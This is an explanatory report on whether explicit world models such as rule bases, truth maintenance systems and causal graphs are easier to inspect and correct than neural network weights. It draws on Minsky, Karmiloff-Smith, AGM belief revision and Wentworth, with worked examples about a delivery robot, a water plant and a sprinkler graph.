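# Whether explicit world models are easier to inspect and correct than trained neural network weights

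## World models, weights and what it means to correct a belief

A world model is the part of a system that represents the state of its surroundings and how they change, and that the system uses to predict and plan. The board and the table of legal moves inside a chess program are a simple example. An AI system's world model can be explicit, meaning that it consists of separate, addressable items such as rules, nodes in a graph, database entries or lines of code. A neural network stores whatever it has learned about the world in its weights rather than in such items. The weights are the millions to trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

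When a system acts on something false, someone has to find the error and correct it. That looks easier in a list of statements than in a trillion numbers, but whether it is depends on what "inspect" and "correct" mean. In this report, a system's beliefs are whatever its predictions and plans rely on, whether or not it has a mind. Inspecting a system means finding out what beliefs it has, and why, without relying only on its outputs. Correcting it means changing a chosen belief and what follows from it, while leaving unrelated beliefs as they were.

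The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives before it acts. He broke prediction into three steps: translate outside events into symbols, derive further symbols from those, and translate the result back into events. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor does this with pulleys on levers, combining oscillations of different frequencies into one that rises and falls as the tide does at a given place. The machine doesn't look like a tide, but Craik counted it as a model because it shares a "relation-structure" with the tide. This definition doesn't require that anyone be able to read the model, so a set of weights would also qualify.

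Early AI researchers wrote their world models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a table from a small model of them. *Business World Model* (2026) recounts how, in 1971, Fikes and Nilsson wrote each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, which made planning a search through possible states. Such models did not extend to messier settings. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s. By 1990 Schmidhuber was training neural networks to model an environment instead, and the current use of the term comes mostly from that line of work. The survey *World Models* (2026) ties the modern term to agents that learn from experience how their actions change the world.

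### The same knowledge as rules and as weights

Suppose a hospital runs a delivery robot on a small rule base. It records that the pharmacy is on floor 3 and that the freight lift stops there, and it includes a rule that the robot can reach any room on a floor where the lift stops. The program combines these to derive the belief that the robot can reach the pharmacy. A causal graph would do a similar job with a node for each variable and an arrow for each influence, say from "lift fault" to "late delivery". So would a program, which a language model may well have written now that such models can code. In each case, a person can point to the entry, node or line that gives the pharmacy's floor.

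A neural network trained on the robot's past trips might make the same deliveries with no such entry. It consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on connectionism, the study of such networks, each unit computes an activation value from the values that other units send it. The weights set how much each incoming value counts, and a negative weight makes one unit inhibit another. The network computes new activations for every input, but its weights change only with further training.

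Training uses gradient descent. The network gives an answer, and the training procedure compares it with the target answer and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Learning in PDP Models*, a handbook chapter on early networks, gives a very simple version called the delta rule, in which the change in a weight equals a small constant (the learning rate) times the error times the sending unit's activation. One example has four weights, a learning rate of 0.25 and inputs of +1 or −1. The first training pattern produces an error of 1, and the procedure changes all four weights by 0.25, some up and some down, without storing a fact in any particular place.

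Training a neural network usually produces a distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a local representation, in which each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A pattern that is not currently active exists nowhere in the network. The connection strengths allow the network to re-create it, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so no single location holds a given memory.

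Hinton and colleagues saw this as one way to implement rule systems and semantic networks (graphs of linked concepts) in parallel hardware, rather than as a rival to them. They thought this implementation had some useful properties that the abstract description leaves out. They also warned that people who wire a network by hand, with one unit per concept, may feel that it is easy to understand, but that this feeling is often an illusion if the combined influence of many units determines what the network does.

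### When a network contains a world model

We know that a rule base contains a world model because somebody wrote it. Researchers must first establish whether a trained network contains one, and for years they argued about this without agreeing on what would count as a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a definition that experimenters can test.

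Their opening example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into input, and a network turns that input into motor commands, producing internal activations along the way. The activations contain a world model if some simple function of them (a weighted sum, for instance) recovers a simplified picture of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In symbols, φ(world) = g(activations), where φ is the simplification a person might make by looking at the room and g is the function that reads the activations. Both must come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. Otherwise the definition would be empty, since one could pick any g and call its output a model.

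Further conditions screen out trivial cases. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts it from the raw input. This condition is strict because simple counts of which words appear together already contain a rough picture of geography and social relations. Finding a map of the world inside a language model is therefore weaker evidence of a learned world model than it may seem. They call a world model "emergent" only if it cannot be read just as simply from the output, as it could be if the network's task were to report what the world model represents.

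The most important condition for correction is that the world model be "causal", meaning that the network actually uses it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an older experiment on a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. Its builders had found a single neuron whose activation tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when they fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Without such a test, a readout may track something the rest of the network ignores, since some weighted sum of thousands of activations will often match a feature of the world that the network doesn't use. Fixing an activation also changes the network's behavior only while the value is held in place. A permanent correction requires changing the weights or building the intervention into the system.

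The definition depends on a network's internal workings, not its performance. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a giant lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues would not say that it had a model of the game. Quanta Magazine describes a case in which researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they closed 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, which suggests that it had learned a patchwork of local habits rather than a street map. This was one model trained for one task, so it is limited evidence about the much larger systems of late 2026. But if a model has no internal map, anyone trying to correct its beliefs about the streets has no single place to make the change.

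The definition has two limits, which also apply to anything that relies on it. First, it covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, so a network could meet it and still lack the part of a world model that planning needs. Second, Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose networks contain at most "local" models, which operate on only some subject matter. They point to a network trained on the board game Othello, in which later studies found an internal representation of the board alongside various brittle rules of thumb. Editing that representation would change only part of what produces the network's moves.

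### Four abilities behind the word "transparent"

People who call a system transparent may mean any of four things, and a system can offer one of them without the others.

The simplest kind of inspection is reading one item, for example learning that the system places the pharmacy on floor 3. A technician can do this with the hospital's rule base by opening a file. For a network, a researcher trains a probe, a simple function of the activations like g above, and learns only about what someone thought to probe for.

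Tracing is finding out why the system holds the item. Readable storage does not guarantee this, since a bare database entry gives the pharmacy's floor but not where the information came from. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes a program that records its reasons. Each reason consists of beliefs that must be present, beliefs that must be absent, and a conclusion. The robot's reason for "can reach the pharmacy" would list the pharmacy's floor and the lift's stops as present and "lift out of service" as absent. The program keeps a conclusion only as long as some non-circular chain of reasons supports it. Critics objected that people seldom remember why they believe things, and that recording and updating reasons takes too much computation. They proposed ranking beliefs by how reluctantly one would give them up. Doyle has a reasonably good answer to the objection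 about computation, which is that a ranking rich enough to recover the reasons from would take at least as much computation to keep up to date as the reasons themselves.

Correcting a belief also requires being able to change it without disturbing unrelated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Neural networks have trouble with this, and so does severe withdrawal, a rule for removing beliefs that logicians have studied. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up under this rule without losing the other.

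A correction must also change whatever follows from the corrected item. If the pharmacy moves to floor 5, where the lift does not stop, the belief that the robot can reach it has to go too. In the dominant theory of belief revision, a correction first removes whatever contradicts the new belief, then adds the new belief and its logical consequences. But what ought to follow depends on how beliefs support one another as well as on which beliefs are held, as an example in the same encyclopedia article shows. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob holds the first, plus the belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still expects her to vote for the subsidy, but Bob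 now expects her not to. Before they learned this, an inspector who read only their opinions about the party and Ms Smith would have found no difference between them.

Logic does not always determine which belief to give up. In Doyle's example, a reasoner holds two unrelated beliefs and learns that they cannot both be true. Dropping either one restores consistency, and neither choice loses less than the other. An explicit model lets a person see that choice, but someone still has to make it.

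### A correction worked in two numbers

Even a network with two weights shows why it is hard to change one stored item without changing others when storage is distributed. Let the weights be w = (1, −0.75). Each question is represented by a pair of numbers, called its key. The network outputs the dot product of the key and the weights, which is found by multiplying each number in the key by the corresponding weight and adding the results. The key (1, 0) gives 1, and the key (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

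Suppose the first answer is wrong and should be 0. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, show that the smallest weight change that removes the whole error points along the key. The change is the error times the key, divided by the key's squared length. The error here is 0 − 1 = −1 and the key has length 1, so the change is (−1, 0) and the weights become (0, −0.75). The first answer is now 0, but the second has changed from 0 to 0 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = −0.6, although it was not meant to change. In a table with one row for each key, overwriting the first row would have left the second at 0.

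The disturbance equals the change in the corrected answer times the overlap (dot product) of the two keys: −1 × 0.6 = −0.6. (If the corrected key did not have length 1, we would also divide by its squared length.) *Learning in PDP Models* derives the same relation for the delta rule. A key at right angles to the corrected one, such as (0, 1), has an overlap of 0, so its answer does not change.

A longer step, (−1, 0.75), protects the second answer and brings the weights to (0, 0), but the problem then occurs elsewhere.

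| Key | Overlap with (1, 0) | Answer before | After the smallest step | After the step that protects (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

A network with two weights can give only two independent answers, so fixing those determines the third. Large networks have many more weights, and some editing methods take advantage of this by looking for changes that leave other answers intact. The two-weight example also overstates the danger to unrelated facts. Hinton and colleagues point out that a network can store a new item by changing a great many weights very slightly. Some of those changes help an unrelated pattern and others hinder it, so their effects mostly cancel, but for a similar pattern they add up. A correction should therefore mainly damage beliefs similar to the corrected one, so an inspector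 would want to check those first.

Overlap is also the reason to use a network. The table has no row for the key (0.8, 0.6), but the original network outputs 0.35, a blend of its outputs for nearby keys. Widrow and Lehr remark that someone who does not need generalisation, meaning useful answers to inputs that were not in the training data, can store the associations in a lookup table and has little need for a neural network. The blend's usefulness depends on whether similar keys belong to similar questions. Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, notes that many demonstrations of sensible generalisation had depended on the experimenter choosing suitably similar patterns.

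Hinton and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example about apes. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes alter the effects of the chimpanzee pattern. Because the gorilla pattern is similar, the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises automatically. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes link the liking for onions only to whatever distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes. A semantic network with one unit per animal does none of this unless its designer adds a mechanism, such as letting activity spread from each concept to its neighbours.

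Hinton and colleagues call unwelcome carry-over interference. It comes from the same arithmetic as the welcome kind, which depends on how similar two patterns are, not on whether one belief follows from another. Suppose the hospital moves its pharmacy to floor 5, where the lift does not stop. The robot should drop its belief that it can reach the pharmacy by lift, but keep the recorded floor of the pathology lab, which may well have a similar pattern. A weight change along the pharmacy's key could easily leave the first belief in place and alter the second. A plain table leaves both entries as they were, so the robot will set off for a room it cannot reach until somebody writes the rule that connects rooms to lift stops.

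## The case that explicit beliefs can be revised on purpose

A rule base that records its reasons can keep the robot from setting off for a pharmacy it cannot reach. When the pharmacy moves, the program looks up every belief that rested on the old floor and withdraws it, and a technician can check each step. People who prefer explicit models usually have something like this in mind. In its strongest form, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

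1. To revise a belief on purpose, a reviser needs access to the belief, to the reasons for it and to the other beliefs that depend on it.
2. An explicit model can store all of these as items that the reviser looks up.
3. A network's weights contain none of them as separate items.
4. So a network that learns by changing its weights is adjusting to error. It is not deliberately revising a belief.

Under the delta rule, an answer with no error produces no change in the weights, even if the network reached it for a bad reason. A bookkeeper who notices that two mistakes in a ledger cancel out can correct both, but gradient descent won't correct such mistakes in a network until a training example exposes one of them.

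The reviser in this argument could be a person reading a file of rules or another part of the same system. The texts behind the argument mostly concern the second case, and a system might well be able to revise its own knowledge stored in a form that no person could read.

### Minsky's problem of opacity

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave the argument its best-known statement in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). He thought symbolic systems and neural networks were both too inflexible and that a capable system would have to combine them. But he considered the most serious limitation of networks to be that the knowledge in their coefficients is "not accessible outside that net", which he called the Problem of Opacity.

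Minsky was thinking of inspection by other parts of the same mind, not by people. Suppose a robot has a network trained to recognise apples and a separate planner that must determine whether apples roll. The planner could look this up in a symbolic description of an apple, but the network contains only weights. Minsky added that a trained network can do only what it has learned, and that making it compute a different measure of similarity, for example, would generally mean changing the whole weight matrix.

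Minsky also argued that opacity makes learning harder. A learner has to work out which part of its knowledge deserves credit for a success, and it has to form new hypotheses, which is difficult if it never formulated the old ones. He therefore expected that networks would stop improving beyond some level of complexity unless they could "crystallize" what they had learned into clear representations of its parts. This forecast now looks wrong about capability, since networks trained by gradient descent parse, plan and reason at levels that no symbolic system of 1990 approached. Minsky did allow that the scale at which networks fail might be large enough for our purposes, and the strongest current models write out long intermediate steps in words, which is arguably the crystallizing he asked for. But neither the gains in capability nor the written steps make the weights themselves easier to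 revise.

Minsky suspected that opacity was so hard to overcome that even brains had barely done it. He proposed that some parts of a brain instead learn to model what other parts do, mostly by watching them from outside like "miniature scientists". Such a model only has to be useful, so it can be wrong. If he was right, people who revise a belief on purpose are often revising a simplified account of what they know, and they manage without the full access that the first premise requires.

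He also conceded that symbolic systems can be opaque. His essay contains three logical formulas about four statements A, B, C and D. Written out in a standard form, they are:

- A or B or C or D
- AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD
- ABC or ABD or ACD or BCD

The formulas mean that at least one, at least two and at least three of the statements are true, although they look unrelated. Every symbol is legible, but the number, which is the one idea a reviser would want to change, is not written explicitly. He also criticized rule bases. As rules accumulate, each new one becomes more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways, so a rule base is less modular than it seems when a programmer fixes a failure by adding a rule. So the second premise holds only for explicit models whose items match the ideas that someone will want to revise.

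Two years earlier, Minsky and Seymour Papert had added an epilogue to the second edition of *Perceptrons*, their book on the limits of simple networks. Minsky quotes a passage in which they argue that a system handling two unrelated tasks at once must keep their representations apart. If one network holds both as distributed patterns, the patterns will interact, and the interaction will be useful only by luck. The more distributed a system is, therefore, the fewer different things it can do at once. Revising a belief also requires keeping representations apart, because the reviser has to compare the old belief with its possible replacement and then be able to return to the old one. Minsky makes this connection himself, arguing that considering alternatives requires storing partial states of the system without mixing them up, so a network needs separate memory for it.

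An undated essay, *Reading Made-Up Minds*, traces the wider complaint about meaningless numbers to the same epilogue. It argues that people have wrongly concluded that nobody can understand a large network's weights from the fact that nobody can write them by hand. A compiled program is also a long string of numbers, and engineers without the source code use decompilers to recover some of it. I think this is a good objection to any version of the third premise that treats weights as unreadable in principle. It does not refute the weaker claim that the weights don't hold a belief, its reasons and whatever depends on it as separate items, so somebody has to extract them.

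### Children who can change what they have mastered

The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith developed the complaint into a theory of what networks lack. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), they accepted that it is useful to combine everything a system knows about a subject into a single structure, but argued that the system can then hardly use one part of that knowledge without the rest. The result, in a phrase that Dennett (1993) quotes in *Learning and Labeling*, is "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system".

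They argued that children get past this stage by representational redescription, which means re-encoding a skill they already have in a form that other parts of the mind can use. Abrahamsen (1993) summarises the levels in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*. At level I, the knowledge is part of a procedure that the child can only run. At level E1, the procedure's parts are explicit, so the child can manipulate them, and at level E+ the child can also access them consciously and put them into words. In Karmiloff-Smith's data across several subjects, level I appeared at ages 3 to 4, level E1 at about 5 and level E+ at 6 to 7.

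The clearest illustration is an experiment in which Karmiloff-Smith asked 54 children between 4 and 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist, and to do the same for a man and an animal. The 4- to 6-year-olds left parts out or changed their size and shape. The 8- to 10-year-olds moved and turned parts, and also added parts from other kinds of things. *Relationships between procedural rigidity and interrepresentational change in children's drawing behavior* (2023) includes examples such as a house with wings and a man with a horse's legs. According to the redescription account, the younger children could draw a man only by following a fixed routine, while the older ones could treat the routine as having separate parts.

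Another of Karmiloff-Smith's examples comes from French, where *un* means both "a" and "one". McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, recounts how children first use *un mouchoir* correctly for "a handkerchief". Later, some say the incorrect *un de mouchoir* to specify "one handkerchief". Then they drop the extra word. Their speech now sounds as it did at the start, but she held that it rests on "qualitatively different representations". If so, someone who studied only the children's speech could not tell the first stage from the last.

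Redescription and gradient descent have different triggers. Karmiloff-Smith thought that success, not failure, drives redescription, with the child reorganising a skill after mastering it. A standard network stops learning once it succeeds. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith therefore wrote that the implicit representation is the endpoint of learning for a network but the starting point for a child.

The evidence from drawing has since weakened. In *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, children drew a man with a beard, a strange man, and an ordinary man with an interruption partway through. Young children could alter a drawing in the middle of the procedure, and they drew the parts in a less rigid order than Karmiloff-Smith had predicted. Picard and Vinter (2005), in *Activités de dessin et flexibilité représentationnelle*, reviewed such work and agreed that flexibility grows with age. But they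 also found that the wording of the instructions affects the results and that the fixed order of steps is a weaker constraint than she had supposed. Older children do revise their drawings more freely, but it is less clear that younger children were unable to change their drawing procedure.

### Whether revision needs rewritten knowledge

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher, accepted most of this account but thought Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had underrated language. They treated the ability to redescribe as the deeper difference and language as one of its effects. Dennett suspected that redescription depends on learning a language. A child who hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may repeat the words near the stove, and elsewhere, long before understanding them. The habit gives the child labels that are easy to recognise on their own, and these become objects the child can store, compare and eventually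 understand.

Dennett illustrates what a label needs with a search for a key in thousands of shoeboxes. Putting a check mark on each searched box saves work, but a faint smudge or dented corner doesn't, because the box might already have had one. By the same reasoning, a polar bear has an elaborate practical grasp of snow but cannot think about snow in general. On his account, deliberate revision therefore requires labels, though others object that a label accomplishes nothing by itself. Dennett also warned against exaggerating how firmly trained knowledge is embedded. For example, a pianist who has trained only the hands will probably learn to use an organ's pedals faster than a beginner.

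Adele Abrahamsen, a psychologist, doubted that the child needs any new representation. Her imaginary child Paloma learns to draw a person by combining concepts such as HEAD and LEG with routines for circles and lines. With practice the routine becomes automatic, and Paloma can no longer connect its parts to the concepts. Later she leaves off the left leg to draw a man who does not exist. Abrahamsen explains this by a new process that uses the old LEG concept to find the right place in the routine. When Paloma later swaps an arm and a leg, she has gained a second process, which rearranges concepts. On this account, her knowledge is the same and only her ways of using it have changed. Antonella Carassa and Maurizio Tirassa (1994) similarly argued that redescription concerns how a system uses its knowledge rather than how it represents it.

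Abrahamsen preferred her account because it assumes less, but she acknowledged that a general process should change every subject at once, whereas Karmiloff-Smith had described change subject by subject. She replied that the ages at which the changes occur cluster enough to leave room for doubt about this. Her account relaxes the second premise, because a reviser may not need the whole skill in explicit form if it has a few explicit concepts and some way of finding where they apply. It still needs those concepts, and the skill must have separable parts to which they can apply.

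Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested one way to give a network separable parts. Engineers could copy a trained network and remove the least relevant units from the copy, while still using the original for its task. Abrahamsen liked the idea but doubted that it would be enough, because a simple network merges the steps of a procedure, and a smaller one might merge them just as thoroughly. She was also wary of using cluster analysis to find the parts, because different algorithms give different parts.

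The psychologist Thomas Shultz thought the challenge was overstated. In *The challenge of representational redescription* (1994), he replied that some computational models already redescribed their knowledge, and that psychologists had yet to produce convincing evidence for modellers to explain. James McClelland, who had helped build the networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith were criticising, was more receptive. Karmiloff-Smith had told him in 1987 that his model of children's judgements about balance scales dealt with only part of the problem, and decades later he agreed that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

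He also described an attempt to build one that does. Andrew Lampinen, a former student of his, started from the fact that one network can translate a pattern of activations in a second network into the weights of a third. The pattern represents what the third network can do. Since networks are good at turning one pattern into another, Lampinen trained one to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it. After training on some games, it could do the same for others. Lampinen also used language to specify the pattern directly.

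This is a counterexample to the claim that a network's knowledge can never become something the rest of the system can work on. The network can switch from winning to losing without first making errors in the new game. But the pattern is not a list of beliefs, and it doesn't record why the strategy works or what else relies on it. McClelland also pointed out that Lampinen set up the redescription himself, whereas a child starts it unprompted. The problem is worse for a human inspector, who may find the pattern as unreadable as the weights it sets, even though another network can transform it.

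### A valve, a pump and a tank

Explicit systems have had a working mechanism for deliberate revision since the 1970s. In a 1978 MIT master's thesis, published the following year, Doyle described a program, which he called a truth maintenance system, that records the reasons for beliefs. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes it as an independent module that maintains beliefs for a problem-solving program. The problem solver draws the inferences, and the module records them and marks every belief "in" (held) or "out" (not held).

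Take a small water plant. A sensor reports that a valve is open, and this report is the recorded reason for the belief "valve open". A power reading supports "pump on". Those two beliefs together support "tank filling". Then a technician learns that the sensor's wiring is faulty and withdraws the report:

1. The module marks the sensor report "out".
2. It looks up what the report supported and finds "valve open". No other reason supports that belief, so it goes out too.
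3. It looks up what "valve open" supported and finds "tank filling", which needed both the valve and the pump. That goes out.
4. It leaves "pump on" alone, because no reason for that belief involves the sensor.

The plant's program no longer contains the belief that the valve is open, but it does not yet contain the belief that the valve is closed. Adding that belief would require a further reason.

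Suppose an inspector had also looked at the valve and reported it open. The module still marks the sensor report "out", but the inspector's report also supports "valve open", so the module keeps that belief and "tank filling", which depends on it.

| Belief | Recorded reasons | Sensor report withdrawn | Sensor report withdrawn, inspector's report still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open | sensor report, or inspector's report if there is one | out | in |
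| Pump on | power reading | in | in |
| Tank filling | valve open and pump on | out | in |

The module can revise its beliefs correctly only if the reasons for them were recorded correctly. If the inspector never went to the valve and merely read the sensor's display, the second reason depends on the first, and both should be withdrawn together. The module will do this if somebody recorded where the inspector's report came from. Otherwise, it will keep a belief that has lost all its support. Circular reasons are less of a danger. If someone added the sensible rule that a filling tank means an open valve, each belief would support the other after the sensor report was withdrawn. Doyle's system does not count circular support, so it would mark both beliefs out.

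de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, changed what the module stores. His version labels every belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. With both reports on file, the label of "valve open" is {sensor} or {inspector}, and the label of "tank filling" is {sensor, power reading} or {inspector, power reading}. To find out what survives without the sensor, the program checks which labels still contain a set that does not mention it. It does not have to follow the chain of retractions at all, and it can compare the plant with and without the sensor side by side. Minsky and Papert had doubted that a single distributed network could do that kind of thing.

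### When the tank does not fill

So far somebody has told the system which belief to withdraw. Suppose instead that the sensor is the only evidence that the valve is open, everyone trusts the wiring, and a technician looks into the tank and sees that the level is not rising. The program's beliefs include that the valve is open, that the pump is on, and that the tank fills when both are true. If the level is not rising, at least one of these beliefs is false. As with the two conflicting beliefs in Doyle's example, logic does not determine which one to drop.

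The record still limits the damage from a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so one bad reading about a tank would justify any conclusion. De Kleer shows how labels prevent this. In his example, assumption A supports b, assumption C supports d, and A and C together support e. The system then learns that b and d cannot both hold, so it records A and C as an incompatible combination, or "nogood". Only e loses its support, because it needed both assumptions. The system can still reason from A or from C separately. Likewise, in the water plant, a contradiction about the tank leaves beliefs about the boiler intact.

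The record can also help narrow the choice when it is combined with error rates. Suppose the sensor, the power reading and the filling rule are each wrong one time in a hundred, independently of each other. When the tank fails to fill, each is equally likely to be at fault. If an inspector with the same error rate independently reports that the valve is open, the valve can be shut only if both reports are wrong, which happens once in 10,000 cases. The chance that the valve is to blame falls from about a third to about half a percent, and the rest is split almost equally between the pump and the rule. The program can find both reports in its record, but the error rates have to come from experience with sensors and inspectors.

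### What the logic of revision requires

The dominant theory of belief revision, usually known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, tries to say what any rational choice must have in common. Their 1985 paper represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set K that contains all its own logical consequences. Let a be the new information. K + a is everything that follows from K and a together, with no attempt to remove contradictions, and K * a is the revised set. The six basic postulates for revision are:

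- **Closure:** K * a contains all its own logical consequences.
- **Success:** K * a contains a.
- **Inclusion:** K * a contains nothing that is not in K + a.
- **Vacuity:** if a does not contradict K, then K * a is simply K + a.
- **Consistency:** K * a is consistent unless a contradicts itself.
- **Extensionality:** logically equivalent pieces of information produce the same revision.

Two more postulates together require that if b is compatible with K * a, then revising by "a and b" gives the same result as revising by a and then simply adding b.

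These eight conditions are sensible but surprisingly weak. A program can satisfy them all whether it gives up its belief about the valve, its belief about the pump, or the rule. A program can also satisfy them if it responds to any contradiction by discarding every old belief and keeping only the new information and its consequences, so that a contradiction about the tank makes it forget what it knew about the boiler.

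Choosing a better revision requires ranking beliefs by how reluctantly the reasoner would give them up, much as Doyle's critics proposed. Gärdenfors and Makinson called this ranking epistemic entrenchment. It has to respect logic, so a belief must be at least as entrenched as any belief that implies it, and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Suppose the plant's designers rank the filling rule highest, then the pump, then the valve. The three beliefs together are then only as entrenched as "valve open", so the reasoner gives up that belief. If the designers rank the pump lowest instead, the same observation makes the reasoner give up "pump on".

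If the beliefs about the valve and the pump rank equally, the result depends on how compound sentences such as "the valve is open or the tank is filling" rank, and if those tie as well, the reasoner loses both beliefs. Few designers will have an opinion about how to rank such sentences. The postulates also cover only one revision at a time, so they do not specify how the ordering should change once the reasoner has learned that the valve sensor was wrong.

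AGM belief sets don record why each belief is held, which makes them differ more seriously from truth maintenance systems. If the reasoner gives up "valve open", the AGM postulates allow it to keep "tank filling", because a tank can fill with that valve shut. A truth maintenance system drops "tank filling" if "valve open" was its only support. This is usually better for someone correcting a system, because a conclusion left over from a discredited sensor is hard to find later. A designer can get the same behavior from an AGM-style theory by revising only the beliefs that somebody entered and deriving the rest again each time.

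### Holism and its price

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine had already argued that the problem extends beyond three suspect beliefs. He held that experience tests our beliefs as a body rather than one by one. We can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, and no statement is immune to revision, even a law of logic. An operator who is attached to the belief that the tank is filling can decide that the technician looked into the wrong tank. Sometimes that is correct, but the success postulate rules it out because it requires the reasoner to accept every new piece of information.

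Holism is also a problem for the second premise. If almost any belief can bear on any other, no file of reasons and dependents is complete, because it contains only the connections that somebody wrote down or that the program derived from them. Minsky made a related point about general rules, which is that outside mathematics, "for all X" is shorthand for something likely to be useful in the current context with suitable methods. The filling rule is an example, since it fails when somebody opens a drain.

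Keeping the record also takes computation. Withdrawing a belief is fast when the reasons are plain, because the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of recorded links. When some reasons contain an "unless", deciding whether there is any acceptable way to mark the beliefs in and out becomes NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Checking a set of ordinary logical sentences for consistency, which AGM revision requires, has the same difficulty. De Kleer's labels can use up memory instead. With 20 assumptions, a single belief could need as many as 184,756 separate sets in its label. Real models are often far from these worst cases.

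However, the record can save enough computation to justify keeping it. In a deliberately artificial puzzle by de Kleer, a program makes three two-way choices, each of which feeds a lengthy calculation. Trying every combination takes 24 calculations. Going back to the most recent choice after each failure takes 14. A program that remembers its results, and which choices caused each failure, can avoid eight of those 14.

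De Kleer's work on faulty electronics shows how explicit reasons can help someone decide which belief to give up. His troubleshooting program assumed that each component worked and predicted the circuit's behavior. When a measurement contradicted a prediction, the program listed the assumptions behind that prediction, any of which might be wrong. It then looked for the measurement that would reveal most about the assumptions it had not yet verified, rather than choosing among them by a ranking. In the water plant, a flow meter on the tank's inlet would be a good choice. If water is coming in, the valve and the pump are both working, and the fault lies with the rule. The program can then withdraw the rule and everything that depended on it. It cannot identify the open drain at the bottom of the tank as the cause if its model contains no drain.

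## The case that a large explicit model would be just as hard to read

The water plant's program is easy to follow because an engineer named one item "valve open" and another "tank filling". The truth maintenance module doesn't use those names, so if somebody replaced them with "k7" and "q2", it would withdraw the same beliefs in the same order, but the technician at the screen couldn't tell what had happened.

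Some AI researchers think scale undermines most of the case for explicit models. They argue that the textbook examples are readable because they are small and labelled by people, and that a model large enough to describe the world would be neither. If so, an inspector would gain very little from replacing a trillion weights with a trillion graph nodes.

### The sprinkler graph without its labels

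The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small causal graph like those used by Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory behind such graphs. In it, the season affects the chance of rain and the chance that somebody runs the sprinkler. Either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

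The graph can be used to calculate how likely a cause is, given what someone has observed. Suppose in one season it rains on 30% of days and the sprinkler runs on 20%, independently, and the sidewalk is wet whenever at least one of these happens. The sidewalk is then wet on 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% of days. Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should put the chance of rain at 0.30 / 0.44, or about 68%. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler already explains the wet sidewalk.

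None of this arithmetic uses the words "rain" or "sprinkler". Wentworth redraws the graph with random strings as labels, and the mathematics is unchanged. He adds that the same code could model his sleep. The season would affect the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both would affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep would affect how much he gets done the next day. Someone with only the arrows and the numbers couldn't tell what the graph was about.

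Readers could still learn something from the network without its labels, for example that one node has two possible causes and that evidence for one makes the other a less likely explanation. But the arrows don't show which cause is rain and which is the sprinkler, since each has one arrow coming in from the season and one going out to the sidewalk. The probabilities might show this, because it rains more in spring and people water more in summer, but only to a reader who has already worked out which value of the first node means spring.

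Wentworth grants that causal graphs are useful for problems other than connecting their nodes to the world. But he thinks that connection is the central problem of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds reliably to trees has learned what that part of the network stands for. A node labelled "tree" needs the same check, because its value might track green things or parks instead, and people may assume from the label that they needn't look. Wentworth even suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because an unlabelled neuron can't give anyone the false impression that they understand it.

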